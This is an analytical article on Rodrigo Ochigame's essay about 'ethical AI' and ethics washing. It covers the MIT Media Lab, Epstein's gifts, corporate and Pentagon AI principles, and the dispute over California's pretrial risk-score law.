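# Rodrigo Ochigame's "The Invention of 'Ethical AI'" and the charge of ethics washing

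## The MIT Media Lab, Epstein's money and the origins of the essay

*The Invention of "Ethical AI"* is an essay by Rodrigo Ochigame that The Intercept, an American investigative news site, published on 20 December 2019. Its subtitle is "How Big Tech Manipulates Academia to Avoid Regulation". Ochigame used "ethical AI" to mean the talk of principles, responsible practices and fixes for biased software that technology companies were sponsoring, not all moral criticism of artificial intelligence. Ochigame argued that the companies promoted this talk, and paid universities to study it, to keep laws from restricting their products.

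Ochigame wrote the essay partly as a witness. For 14 months, until 15 August 2019, Ochigame was a graduate student researcher in the AI ethics group that Joichi "Joi" Ito ran at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) Media Lab. The essay quotes the group's emails and describes meetings that Ochigame attended. Ochigame has since completed a doctorate at MIT and is now an assistant professor at Leiden University, whose profile page describes Ochigame as a historian and anthropologist of computing who is writing a book on unorthodox models of computational reasoning during the Cold War. The Institute of Network Cultures in Amsterdam reprinted the essay in 2022 in the collection *Economies of Virtue*.

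Ito was a Japanese entrepreneur and venture capitalist who had left two American universities without a degree. He had run Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind a widely used set of free copyright licences, before he became director of the Media Lab, an interdisciplinary research centre, in 2011. Membership fees from about 90 companies supplied most of the lab's annual budget of roughly $75 million, and raising money was a core part of the director's job. In 2016 President Barack Obama called Ito an "expert" on AI and ethics. Ochigame found this strange because Ito had no formal training in the field, which, according to the essay, barely existed before 2017.

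### The MIT-Harvard fund

Much of Ito's influence on that field came through the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, which the Media Lab anchored with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. Omidyar Network's launch announcement of 10 January 2017, *MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions*, put the fund at $27 million. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Omidyar Network, the investment firm of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, committed $10 million each. The Knight Foundation committed $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and Raptor Group founder Jim Pallotta committed $1 million each. An evaluation by the consultancy Caribou Digital, Etulain, Barry and Horváth's *Ethics and governance of AI evaluation report* (2022), gives a total of $26 million and leaves Pallotta out.

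None of the big technology companies appears on the list of donors. The money was close to them all the same: Hoffman and Omidyar, who both made their fortunes in Silicon Valley, supplied about three quarters of it, and Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board. Ito, for his part, sat on the board of the Knight Foundation until September 2019. Ochigame did not treat the fund as simply corporate, however. In an email that the essay quotes, Ochigame told Ito that tens of millions of dollars from foundations and individuals ought to leave the lab free to defy the industry. (Omidyar also funds The Intercept, as the essay discloses.)

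The fund's first director, Tim Hwang, had been Google's global public policy lead on AI, as his biography at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, confirms. Ochigame cites the appointment as a sign of the fund's close ties to the industry. Hwang answered to an 18-person steering committee with six voting members, and the process for selecting grantees was informal. Etulain and colleagues describe a deliberate "Silicon Valley mindset" of quick decisions and say that the director and the two anchor institutions found most of the outside grantees through their own networks.

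Those two institutions were also the main beneficiaries. They received $5.9 million of the $7.6 million awarded in the first round of grants, according to the Berkman Klein Center's announcement. By the time the fund closed in 2022, it had paid $23.3 million to 39 grantees. Berkman Klein received $8.3 million of this and the Media Lab $6.2 million, together 62 per cent of the total. Part of the Media Lab's share supported the Moral Machine, a project on the choices self-driving cars should make in accidents. The fund also gave $662,000 to the AI Now Institute at New York University and $750,000 in seed money to The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology. It helped a small workshop on fairness in machine learning grow into the independent conference now called FAccT, which Google, Facebook and Microsoft also sponsored.

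One grant conflicts with the idea that ethics money serves to prevent restrictive laws. The fund gave $500,000 to the Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which used part of it to hire a policy lawyer and then campaigned successfully for local bans on government face surveillance, the kind of law Ochigame wanted. The branch linked the bans to the grant. Etulain and colleagues worked for the foundation that managed the fund's money and relied heavily on what grantees told them (only eight of 37 answered the survey), so their general claims of impact deserve some caution. The bans, however, are a matter of public record.

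### Epstein's gifts and MIT's inquiry

Jeffrey Epstein did not donate to the fund, but he gave money to MIT by other routes. The financier pleaded guilty in Florida in 2008 to two prostitution offences, one involving a minor. The fullest account of his gifts is *Report Concerning Jeffrey Epstein's Interactions with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology* (Braceras, Chunias and Martin, 2020), written by lawyers at Goodwin Procter, whom MIT engaged in September 2019. They counted ten gifts totalling $850,000.

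| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | $100,000 | Research by Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI |
| June and December 2012 | $100,000 | Research by Seth Lloyd, professor of mechanical engineering |
| May 2013 | $100,000 | Media Lab, for use at Ito's discretion |
| November 2013, July and September 2014 | $300,000 | Media Lab, research by Joscha Bach |
| 2015 and 2017 | $125,000 | Media Lab, research by Neri Oxman |
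| June 2017 | $125,000 | Research by Lloyd |

Under Ito, the Media Lab received $525,000 from Epstein. Ito's private ventures received more than twice as much. Epstein put $250,000 into a company that commercialised MIT technology and $1 million into a $9 million investment fund that Ito managed.

Ito met Epstein at a conference in February 2013. In March a Media Lab staff member sent Ito a link to Epstein's Wikipedia page and warned that the lab perhaps should not work with him. The first gift to the lab arrived in May. Three MIT vice-presidents (the general counsel, the head of fundraising and the treasurer) then learned of the gift and of Epstein's criminal record. As a compromise, they decided that MIT would take his money so long as the sums stayed fairly small and nobody publicised them, so that Epstein could not use the gifts to launder his reputation. The lab accepted his money on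 those terms until 2017.

In July 2019 federal agents arrested Epstein on sex-trafficking charges, and in August he died in custody. Ito published an apology that month, admitting that he had taken Epstein's money for the lab and for his own investment funds. He did not mention that Epstein had pleaded guilty before he took the money. Ochigame stopped working for Ito on 15 August, immediately after the apology. On 7 September, after The New Yorker reported on how the lab had handled the gifts, Ito resigned from MIT. He also gave up a visiting professorship at Harvard Law School and his seats on the boards of the Knight Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation and the New York Times Company.

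Ito and MIT's administration both helped hide the source of the money. Ochigame, writing three weeks before the lawyers reported, followed The New Yorker in saying that Ito had taken numerous steps to keep Epstein's name out of official records. Axios' *MIT investigation reveals Epstein-related loophole* (2020) highlighted Ito's suggestion that MIT "swap donations with someone else's foundation". The administration also made secrecy a condition of the gifts. According to a statement by the executive committee of MIT's governing board, some senior administrators sidestepped the donor database by reclassifying the gifts as "anonymous", so that only a few people could see their number and size.

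The lawyers interviewed 59 people and reviewed more than 610,000 emails and other documents. They concluded that Ito and Lloyd, not the central administration, had driven the gifts that followed Epstein's conviction, and that MIT's president had no part in approving them. Because MIT had no policy on controversial donors, the lawyers could not say that accepting the money violated policy, but they attributed the decision to "collective and significant errors in judgment".

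### What the 2026 files changed

In 2014 Epstein boasted of arranging two anonymous gifts to the Media Lab: $2 million from Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates and $5 million from the investor Leon Black. The 2020 report did not settle whether he had. Gates's representatives told the lawyers that Epstein had nothing to do with the Gates gift. *MIT releases results of fact-finding on engagements with Jeffrey Epstein*, the university's own summary, published by MIT News, reported that the inquiry had found no evidence that Epstein arranged gifts from other wealthy people.

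On 30 January 2026 the US Justice Department released about three million pages of records on Epstein, and MIT's student newspaper searched them for references to the university. The Tech's *New emails show Epstein's ties to MIT donations from Bill Gates* quotes an October 2014 exchange, with the subject line "Re: MIT", in which a senior Gates adviser told Epstein when the wire transfer would go out. A month later Epstein asked the adviser whether MIT had received the donation. Ito himself emailed Epstein about money from Black in 2015. He passed on a colleague's question about whether Black wished to stay anonymous, and told Epstein that the first $1 million had come in and that he was waiting for the other $4 million. He also forwarded a message that said the pledge payment was due before the end of the year and asked how to handle a reminder. Epstein told him to send one.

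These emails show that Epstein acted as a go-between for Black's gift, with Ito's knowledge, and they make the denial on Gates's behalf hard to sustain. They do not show that the money was Epstein's own, so the lawyers' finding on that narrower point still stands. They mainly increase the sum linked to Epstein. The two gifts came to $7 million, more than 13 times what he gave the lab himself under Ito. A second article, The Tech's *Epstein's ties with MIT further revealed in latest DOJ document release* (2026), adds that a trust Epstein drew up in 2014 named MIT as a contingent beneficiary, for a student aid fund that would have carried his name.

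Ito, by then president of a Japanese university, responded in a statement in March 2026. He expressed regret for the concern that coverage of his emails had caused and said that he had never seen evidence of Epstein's crimes. He stressed that senior administrators had approved the gifts and set the conditions, and complained that news reports wrongly described Epstein as a "disqualified" donor. The 2020 report supports him on both points. Ito also said that the report had confirmed that he broke no law or policy. The findings that MIT News quotes are narrower. They clear the senior team of breaking laws or policies and state that there was no policy for the gifts to violate. Ito did not discuss the Gates and Black gifts or Epstein's investments in his own ventures. He announced that he would leave two advisory roles with the Japanese government at the end of the month.

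### What the affair does in the argument

In Ochigame's essay, the Epstein affair explains why Ochigame spoke out and casts doubt on Ito as an authority on ethics. The essay names Signe Swenson, a former Media Lab employee who had gone public about the gifts, as an inspiration. Ito had courted a convicted sex offender for money over the objections of his own staff, so his prominence in the field calls for some explanation other than expertise. The essay's explanation is that technology companies had a use for "ethical AI" and for the people who championed it.

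That explanation has to rest on other evidence, because the essay neither shows nor claims that Epstein paid for research on AI ethics. Of the gifts to the Media Lab, $425,000 went to the work of Bach, who studies AI and cognition, and Oxman, a designer. Ito could spend the remaining $100,000 as he liked, so a link to the ethics group is conceivable, but Ochigame presents no evidence of one. According to Braceras and colleagues, Ito also hoped to get larger gifts from Epstein, including a professorship in Minsky's name and a $12 million fellowship programme in "antidisciplinary science", but none of these was for AI ethics. Ochigame learned of the gifts only from Ito's apology and the press. Ochigame did see at first hand how Ito and his colleagues dealt with technology companies, and that testimony does not depend on Epstein's involvement.

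### Ethics washing before the essay

Ochigame's charge already had a name, "ethics washing", modelled on "greenwashing". It means using the language of ethics to deflect criticism and avoid binding regulation without changing conduct much. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021) defines it in almost the same terms. The charge is hard to prove, because the critic has to show both that the talk of ethics helps to keep regulation away and that conduct has changed little. A company that publishes principles and goes on as before may have failed to live up to them, and a company that lobbies against a law may still have improved its products.

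Talk of AI ethics had become common by 2018. Green cites a study of 36 prominent statements of AI principles, of which two were from 2014 and 16 from 2018. In the same years the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had harvested the data of millions of Facebook users, and that Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage.

Ben Wagner, a technology policy researcher, made the academic case in a 2018 chapter titled "Ethics as an Escape from Regulation". He argued that governments and companies that could not or would not regulate were turning to ethics as the easy option. He warned of both ethics washing and "ethics shopping", in which an organisation picks whichever set of principles suits it. Wagner still saw a role for ethics, and he proposed conditions to separate serious efforts from the rest, including independent outside oversight and a rule that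 ethical commitments must never replace fundamental rights.

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger was one of the 52 experts who drew up AI ethics guidelines for the European Commission. In April 2019 he wrote in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that he and a colleague had spent months on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out, including lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. The group's chairman, a former Nokia executive, asked him to remove the word "non-negotiable". Industry representatives and others who wanted a "positive vision" then insisted on removing the term "red lines" as well, and the published guidelines referred only to "critical concerns". This is one participant's account, but it identifies specific changes to the text, which most accusations of ethics washing do not.

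Later that month Metzinger told a conference of university leaders in Paris that companies were cultivating ethical debates to delay or avoid regulation. *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (Times Higher Education, 2019) also reports that he attacked the Technical University of Munich for accepting $7.5 million from Facebook to found an AI ethics centre. The centre's head, Christoph Lütge, replied that it had no obligation to Facebook and that results mattered more than a donor's motives. Metzinger thought that industry had dominated the European guidelines and that they lacked substance, but he called them the best in the world at the time.

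Ochigame's essay does not use the term "ethics washing", although the Munich gift is among its examples. The essay came out eight months after Metzinger's article. Its evidence, like Metzinger's, was what people in the field wrote to one another and said in private meetings about the companies they worked with, but it came from an American university.

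## Ochigame's case that industry shaped "ethical AI"

Ochigame asked why AI ethics had gained institutes, conferences and corporate sponsors within a few years, when earlier AI researchers had shown little interest in it. Writing in The Intercept, Ochigame argued that technology companies had come to need the subject. In 2018 a run of scandals led workers and campaigners to demand legal limits on what the companies sold. The companies responded with ethical principles and software for detecting bias, and their money and staff reached universities. Academics, sincere or not, then made it easier to believe that the industry could supervise itself.

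### From scandals to principles

The Cambridge Analytica affair and Google's drone work for the Pentagon both became public in March 2018. Over the next six months, the public learned that Amazon was selling facial recognition to police departments, that Microsoft had a contract with ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, and that IBM had secretly worked with the New York police on facial recognition and on software that classified people in surveillance footage by race. Thousands of employees protested or signed petitions under the slogan #TechWontBuildIt. Several grassroots campaigns pushed for laws, such as a ban on police use of facial recognition.

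Ochigame argues that the companies tried to turn the discussion to voluntary principles, "bias" and "fairness". This replaces the campaigner's question of whether the police should have facial recognition at all with the fairness engineer's question of whether it makes more mistakes with some groups of people than with others. Once the engineer has fixed that disparity, her employer can go on selling the technology.

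The table pairs each company's trouble in 2018 with the ethics initiatives on Ochigame's list.

| Company | What came to light in 2018 | Ethics initiatives |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | March: a political consultancy had data on more than 50 million users | May 2018: Fairness Flow, a tool to search for bias. January 2019: $7.5 million for an AI ethics centre in Munich |
| Google | March: computer vision for the Pentagon | June 2018: "responsible practices" for AI. April 2019: cancelled its AI ethics council after a backlash over one member, the president of the right-wing Heritage Foundation |
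| Amazon | May: facial recognition for police | March 2019: a $20 million programme on fairness in AI with the National Science Foundation |
| Microsoft | June: contract with ICE | January 2018: "ethical principles" for AI, starting with fairness |
| IBM | September: surveillance work with New York police | September 2018: AI Fairness 360, a tool to check data and models for bias |

The dates fit the argument for Facebook, Google and Amazon, but not for Microsoft, which published its principles two months before the first scandal on the list. Even earlier, the five companies had founded the Partnership on AI (PAI), a nonprofit with academic and civil society members, in 2016, and the MIT-Harvard fund had followed in January 2017. So the scandals cannot have started the corporate interest in ethics, though they may well have intensified it. Ochigame in fact dated the industry's effort to 2016.

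Amazon and the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds research, intended to pay about $10 million each over three years towards the $20 million programme on fair AI, according to Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021). In its call for proposals, NSF (2019) put Amazon's name in the programme's title but kept the choice of projects to itself. AIwire (2019) quoted the agency's assurance that Amazon would "not play a role in the selection of proposals" and reported that sceptics still worried about big companies' influence over standards for fair AI. The sceptics had some reason to worry, because a sponsor can help choose a programme's topic without seeing any proposals. Research on how to make AI fair takes for granted that someone will use it.

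Facebook planned closer involvement in the research it funded. In *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute*, Facebook's director of applied machine learning, Quiñonero Candela (2019), described the institute as independent and said it would seek other funders. He also said that Facebook looked forward to offering "an industry perspective on academic research proposals", which would make them "more actionable and impactful". An advisory board with members from academia, civil society and industry would help choose the research questions. Facebook expected to comment on projects before they began, though these arrangements did not give it a veto.

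### Three kinds of regulation

To describe what the companies wanted, Ochigame distinguished three ways in which a government can treat a technology:

- **No law.** Ethical principles and responsible practices remain voluntary.
- **Moderate law.** The government encourages or requires technical adjustments that do not conflict much with profits.
- **Restrictive law.** The government curbs the use of the technology or bans it.

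Ochigame expected companies to accept either no law or a moderate one, because both let them keep their product and their customers. Vendors can pay for bias tests on facial recognition if a law requires them, but they lose the market if a law bans police from using it. Big companies may even prefer a moderate law to none, since they can afford compliance specialists more easily than their smaller rivals can. Talk of "ethical AI" helps them in both cases. Voluntary principles support the claim that no law is needed, and if legislators act anyway, fairness research gives legislators a milder option than a ban. Ochigame's main example was facial recognition, where Microsoft lobbied for bias tests while several cities passed bans.

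This scheme answers the objection that some companies asked for regulation. Microsoft did so in *The Future Computed* (2018), the book in which it published its principles. In the foreword, the executives Brad Smith and Harry Shum wrote that AI had to mature before anyone could write rules for it. Society should then agree on principles and companies should develop best practices, after which governments would be in a better position to legislate. They expected this to take more than a couple of years but less than two decades, which is almost a timetable for having no law at first and moderate law later.

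The same foreword counts against a cruder version of the charge, that companies wanted no regulation at all. Smith and Shum called the view that principles and best practices are enough "unrealistic and even misguided", and wrote that harmful uses of AI would require "a new generation of laws". A company of the kind Ochigame described could still publish this, as long as the laws came late and left its products on sale.

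Ochigame defined moderate law partly by its small effect on profits, so the claim that companies accept moderate law is close to true by definition. The claims that they oppose restrictive law and use ethics to prevent it are easier to test. This requires looking at what companies did when a legislature considered a particular bill.

### Money and people in universities

After MIT and Harvard, Ochigame wrote, many other universities and new institutes took industry money to work on AI ethics, and most were headed by current or former technology executives. The essay gives five examples. A Microsoft researcher directed the Data & Society Research Institute, and Microsoft provided its initial grant. Another Microsoft researcher co-founded the AI Now Institute at New York University, which received part of its funding from Microsoft, Google and Google's AI subsidiary, DeepMind. A former Google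 vice-president co-directed Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, a Microsoft veteran headed the data sciences division at Berkeley, and a member of Amazon's board headed MIT's new Schwarzman College of Computing. Ito was in frequent contact with the executives and planners of all five organizations.

Ochigame identified corporate funding at Data & Society and AI Now. For Stanford, Berkeley and MIT, the evidence is the career of the person in charge. A career at Google may well affect what a director thinks is worth studying, but it is not corporate funding. Ochigame did not discuss what any of the five institutes published, so the examples show that the industry and the universities had close ties, but not how those ties affected the research.

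Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues (2022), in *Economies of Virtue*, the collection that reprinted the essay, suggest how industry could influence research without anyone giving orders. Companies sponsor conferences, form research partnerships and share staff with universities. Governments give universities less money, and universities press their staff to bring in grants, so scholars move towards subjects that attract funding. The editors, early and mid-career researchers in Australia, found that AI ethics was "eminently fundable". They included themselves in the criticism, although their own grant of 9,000 Australian dollars came from an academy that depends mainly on government grants and members' subscriptions. Their account supports Ochigame on the influence of money. It also reduces the need for a lobbying plan to explain that influence, because underfunded universities would drift towards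 a rich industry's interests anyway.

Finally, Ochigame wrote that corporate ethics initiatives often cited academic research that Ito had supported, at least in part through the MIT-Harvard fund. In Ochigame's argument, this lent MIT's reputation to the case for self-regulation. In February 2019 MIT celebrated the opening of its $1 billion computing college with a panel called "Computing for the People: Ethics and AI". Ito sat on the panel with former defence secretary Ashton Carter and current and former executives of Microsoft and Google.

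### What Ochigame heard from insiders

Ochigame's evidence includes conversations and emails as well as the public record. In 2017 Ochigame took a Harvard course taught by the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and interviewed her about her work on fairness. While at Microsoft, Dwork had been the lead author of a 2012 paper that, in Ochigame's view, arguably founded the field of "algorithmic fairness", which tries to define mathematically when software treats people fairly. Dwork said discriminatory advertising had long concerned her personally. Microsoft managers had also encouraged the work, because the company was developing a new online advertising system and saw a commercial advantage in a service "free of regulatory problems". Ochigame believed Dwork's own intentions were honest. Microsoft declined to comment.

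This episode ties fairness research to a commercial motive more directly than any other in the essay. But the motive was to avoid trouble with regulators, which is different from preventing new laws, and the conversations with managers took place years before the scandals of 2018.

Ito also told Ochigame that he informally advised Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, on which academic AI ethicists Schmidt's private foundation should fund. Ito once asked Ochigame whether Schmidt should fund a certain professor. Ochigame has direct knowledge only of that conversation and relies on Ito's word for the rest. The story shows how few people could affect who got money. Ochigame did not report what advice Ito gave, whether the professor received a grant, or whether anyone considered the professor's views on regulation.

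Ochigame also watched Ito raise money from people whose businesses he criticised. In late 2018 David Siegel, a hedge fund billionaire and member of MIT's governing board, suggested that search and social media companies set up a body to regulate themselves, modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American securities firms. Ito replied that he had concerns about self-regulation and mentioned Facebook's part in the genocide of the Rohingya in Myanmar. He also described Siegel as a "potential funder". Ochigame saw this often enough to conclude that friendly criticism could help an academic ethicist do business with the person they criticised.

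In January 2019 Ochigame and several colleagues joined a meeting between Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and founding co-chair of PAI. By Ochigame's account, the two men discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had become a "whitewashing" effort, though they said their original intentions had been nobler. Ito had written much the same in a message before the meeting. He wrote that Suleyman had meant PAI to be "much more substantive" and that "it's just taking the trajectory that these things take". Neither man responded to requests for comment on the essay.

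This is strong evidence about what PAI had become, since both men had a stake in its reputation. It is also evidence that Suleyman did not set out to create a front. He and Ito may have described their early motives too favorably, but Ochigame offered nothing to contradict them.

### The Pentagon's principles

Ochigame then extended the argument to the armed forces. The Defense Innovation Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, published recommendations on the ethics of military AI in autumn 2019, a few weeks before the essay came out. Schmidt chaired the board, and its members included executives from Google, Microsoft and Facebook. Under the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, military AI should be:

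- responsible, so that people remain answerable for what it does;
- equitable, so that unintended bias does not harm people;
- traceable, so that experts can understand and audit it;
- reliable, within a defined use for which engineers have tested it;
- governable, so that people or automatic controls can switch it off if it misbehaves.

Ochigame singled out two remarks about bias in the Defense Innovation Board's *DIB AI Principles supporting document*. The board explained that it had kept the word "fairness" out of the principle because of a Pentagon mantra "that fights should not be fair", and added that some systems would be "permissibly and justifiably biased" so as to target enemy combatants more successfully. Ochigame quoted both remarks accurately but left out the end of the second, where the board said that the same systems should "minimize any pernicious impact on civilians". The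 board wanted weapons that distinguish combatants from everyone else. Much of its discussion of equity concerned the department's own personnel, who might lose promotions because of software trained on biased records. The board comes across as more callous in the essay than in the full passage.

Ochigame could have made the point better by quoting the board's statement that it had designed the principles "neither to gloss over contentious issues nor restrict the Department's capabilities". None of the five principles rules out any weapon or use. Ochigame's underlying complaint was that the Pentagon's idea of ethics left no room for options such as prohibiting drones for targeted killing. The board had met people likely to favour prohibitions. Its list of participants includes a representative of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, as well as Ito and employees of Google, Microsoft and Facebook.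 For expertise on fairness, it cited Google's and Microsoft's collections of research papers, IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Dwork's paper. The essay's claim that corporate research on ethics was later treated as outside authority is easy to verify in this case.

Ochigame also pointed out that the recommendations appeared less than a week after the Pentagon awarded Microsoft a $10 billion cloud computing contract. The timing proves little, because the Pentagon had asked for the principles in July 2018 and the board spent 15 months on them. The conflict of interest is a better reason for suspicion, since executives of companies that sold AI were advising a customer on how to buy and use it.

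In February 2020, two months after the essay, the Pentagon adopted the five principles for combat and non-combat uses, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*. The wording in *A Closer Look*, by the Pentagon's AI centre (JAIC), is slightly weaker on bias than the board's. The department promised to "minimize unintended bias", whereas the board had said "avoid" and had mentioned harm to persons. The adopted text omits the passage about permissible bias, although the word "unintended" still allows for the idea that some bias is permissible.

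The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles turned out to be easy to redefine. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared, "Gone are the days of equitable AI", according to Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Hegseth's strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's new name for the Pentagon, requires contracts for AI services to permit "any lawful use" and orders officials to bring existing AI guidance into line. *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026 by GAO, Congress's auditor, still treats the 2020 principles as the basis of the department's approach. But GAO also surveyed officials on ten AI projects, and four said their project's requirements did not match the department's later guidelines on responsible AI, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report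 shows* (2026). The office that promotes those guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

All this supports Ochigame's view that voluntary principles are a poor substitute for law. But Hegseth ordered the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He evidently thought that companies' own rules could restrict the military, which suggests that corporate ethics sometimes has a practical effect.

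### Alignment, intent and effect

Ochigame's essay makes three claims that call for different evidence. It claims that talk of "ethical AI" suited the industry, that companies promoted this talk to avoid restrictive laws, and, most boldly, that industry money created the field.

Ochigame's claim that "ethical AI" aligned with industry's interests has the best support. Companies facing demands to stop selling certain products announced measures that let them continue the sales. Microsoft proposed agreeing on principles before passing laws, a board full of technology executives wrote principles that restricted nothing, and two insiders spoke of "whitewashing". This evidence holds whatever anyone privately wanted. The alignment also doesn't make fairness research worthless. Amazon abandoned an experimental recruiting program because it favoured men, and such a program harms women whether or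 not fairness research suits Amazon.

The essay is weaker on intent. Ochigame called the promotion of "ethical AI" a "strategic lobbying effort", which implies a plan, but quoted no internal company document that lays one out. Dwork's account concerns managers at one company and a single advertising product. An email from PAI's staff about a California bill shows they hoped to influence legislation, but not that the member companies had founded PAI for that purpose. Ito and Suleyman said they had started with better aims.

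Ochigame replied that the lobby had succeeded "regardless of individual actors' intentions". This is a reasonable claim about results, because if companies keep funding work that suits them and lose interest in work that doesn't, the field will come to favor their interests without anyone planning it. But then "strategic" is the wrong word, and so is "manipulates" in the essay's subtitle, since both imply intent.

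The claim about effect is the least supported, though it needs the most evidence. Ochigame wrote of "a field conjured by a corporate lobby", while acknowledging that a handful of papers on the subject had appeared before 2016. The essay gives only two corporate sums for AI ethics research, Facebook's $7.5 million and Amazon's part of the NSF programme, which together come to about $17.5 million. The MIT-Harvard fund was larger, but none of the big companies paid into it, and its donors' ties to the industry are a looser connection than "conjured" suggests.

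Ochigame also wrote that "the majority of well-funded work" on ethical AI fitted the lobby's agenda of voluntary or moderate adjustment, but gives no count to support this and does not say how much funding counts as "well-funded". Ochigame exempts some research as useful and nuanced, especially in the humanities and social sciences, without saying how much. Checking the claim would require listing the grants, identifying who paid for each, and sorting the resulting papers by the kind of regulation they favour. It would also require comparing industry-funded work with the rest, because researchers on public grants may like technical fixes just as much.

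## Two test cases: pretrial risk scores and police facial recognition

The essay discusses two areas of law that can test Ochigame's account of corporate motives. One is bail in California, where Ochigame's research group and the Partnership on AI disagreed over a new law, S.B. 10. The other is police use of facial recognition, which several American cities banned in 2019 while Microsoft lobbied for milder rules. Ochigame saw the bail dispute from the inside, but the companies had much more money at stake in facial recognition.

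### How a pretrial risk score works

Many American courts release defendants before trial if they can post cash bail, so poor defendants often stay in jail while richer ones go home. A pretrial risk assessment tool is a statistical model that scores how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again before trial. It gives judges a basis other than money for deciding whom to release.

To build a pretrial risk tool, a developer takes records of past defendants and looks for facts about them, such as age or criminal history, that correlated with a missed court date or a new arrest. Most developers use regression, which weights the facts to best predict the outcome. For a new defendant, the tool adds up the weighted facts and turns the total into a band such as "low", "medium" or "high" risk. These bands can mislead. The Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools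 in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* gives the example of a tool with five levels, in which only 35 per cent of defendants at the top level missed their trial or were rearrested before it.

A bigger problem is that the tools don't predict quite what courts need. A court wants to know whether the defendant will commit a crime serious enough to justify detention, but nobody has a record of every crime, so developers use arrests instead. Arrests depend on what the police do and whether anyone reports the crime, as well as on what the defendant does. Black and white Americans use marijuana at similar rates, but police are much more likely to arrest Black Americans for possessing it. Victims reported fewer than half of violent crimes to the police between 2006 and 2010, while banks report nearly every robbery. Missed court dates are also ambiguous, because the data rarely separate defendants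 who fled from those who had no transport or childcare. Leaving race out of the model doesn't help much, since other inputs, such as how many of a defendant's friends have been arrested, partly stand in for it. The Partnership on AI does, however, cite surveys suggesting that arrest rates match actual offending across demographic groups for certain crimes in certain places.

A tool can pass a sensible test of fairness and still reproduce a bias in policing. Suppose that it sorts 100 people in Group A and 100 in Group B into high and low risk, and that in both groups police later rearrest 60 per cent of the high-risk people and 10 per cent of the low-risk people. The tool is then calibrated, meaning that each label carries the same chance of rearrest in both groups. Now suppose that police rearrest 40 people in Group A and 20 in Group B. Given those rates, the tool must have labelled 60 people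 in Group A and 20 in Group B as high-risk. Of the 60 people in Group A who were not rearrested, 24 had been labelled high-risk, a false alarm rate of 40 per cent. In Group B it was 8 out of 80, or 10 per cent. A tool cannot have both calibrated labels and equal error rates unless the groups have equal rearrest rates or it predicts perfectly. Neither calibration nor error rates can show whether Group A has more arrests only because police watch it more closely.

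### The Media Lab's own proposal

The Media Lab had taken a position on these tools before Ochigame arrived. In *Interventions over Predictions*, Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2018) argued that the debate over accuracy and bias had left out the question of what the tools were for. Ito and the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain were two of the five authors, and the MIT-Harvard fund paid for the research.

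They objected that a court can use prediction to decide whom not to release, but can learn little from it about what would help. Regression identifies factors that correlate with rearrest, whether or not they cause it. In the paper's example, heavy policing leads to both more arrests and more resentment of the police. Resentment will therefore predict rearrest, and a court might send the defendant to therapy for "antisocial" attitudes. The therapy will not reduce arrests if the policing stays the same.

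Barabas and colleagues wanted researchers to test interventions instead, using randomized trials where possible. They cited a Philadelphia trial in which, by their account, light supervision of low-risk offenders reduced new crime more than intensive supervision did. They also pointed to evidence that high bail increases reoffending in the long run, often because defendants who cannot pay stay in jail.

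The paper called the fairness debate a conceptual dead end, which is evidence that the fund's money did not go only to technical fixes for bias. But the paper still favored using risk assessment to diagnose what drives crime, and it proposed that machine learning could help identify possible causes to test. Ochigame, who was not an author, later took a stronger position, writing that subsequent research with colleagues at the lab had led them to oppose using the tools to decide whom to jail.

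### The dispute over S.B. 10

California legislators introduced S.B. 10 in December 2016. Human Rights Watch and a branch of the ACLU were among its early supporters, according to Bolts' *California Could End Cash Bail. But is This Alternative Any Better?* The version that Governor Jerry Brown signed in 2018 abolished cash bail and brought in risk assessments to advise judges. As KQED's *Voters Reject Proposition 25, Preserving Cash Bail in California* (2020) describes it, most people arrested for misdemeanours would have gone free automatically, people accused of violent crimes would have stayed in jail, and those accused of less serious felonies could have argued their case before a judge. Human Rights Watch turned against the law because it gave judges wide powers to detain people before trial.

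The Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, had to work out the details. It drafted one rule on the proper use of risk scores and another on releasing medium-risk defendants, and asked for public comments by 14 December (Judicial Council of California, 2018). S.B. 10 also required the council to address "implicit bias" in the tools.

In November 2018 PAI's staff asked its academic members to contribute to a joint statement to the council. "We believe there is room to impact this legislation", the staff wrote. At its launch PAI had said it did "not intend to lobby government or other policymaking bodies", as Fortune (2016) reported. Ochigame concedes that the statement may not have legally counted as lobbying, and answering a public call for comments is a fairly mild way to influence policy. But it goes further than PAI's director had suggested that April, when she told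 a congressional hearing that PAI was merely "a resource to policymakers".

Ochigame and three colleagues at the Media Lab objected to the draft in December. One wrote to Ito and others that the draft seemed to endorse risk assessment by treating its faults as a technical problem that better data could solve. Another thought it was weak and risked making the tools look legitimate. The third called PAI's work on criminal justice "quite alarming" and added, "Neither ACLU nor MIT nor any non-profit has any power in PAI."

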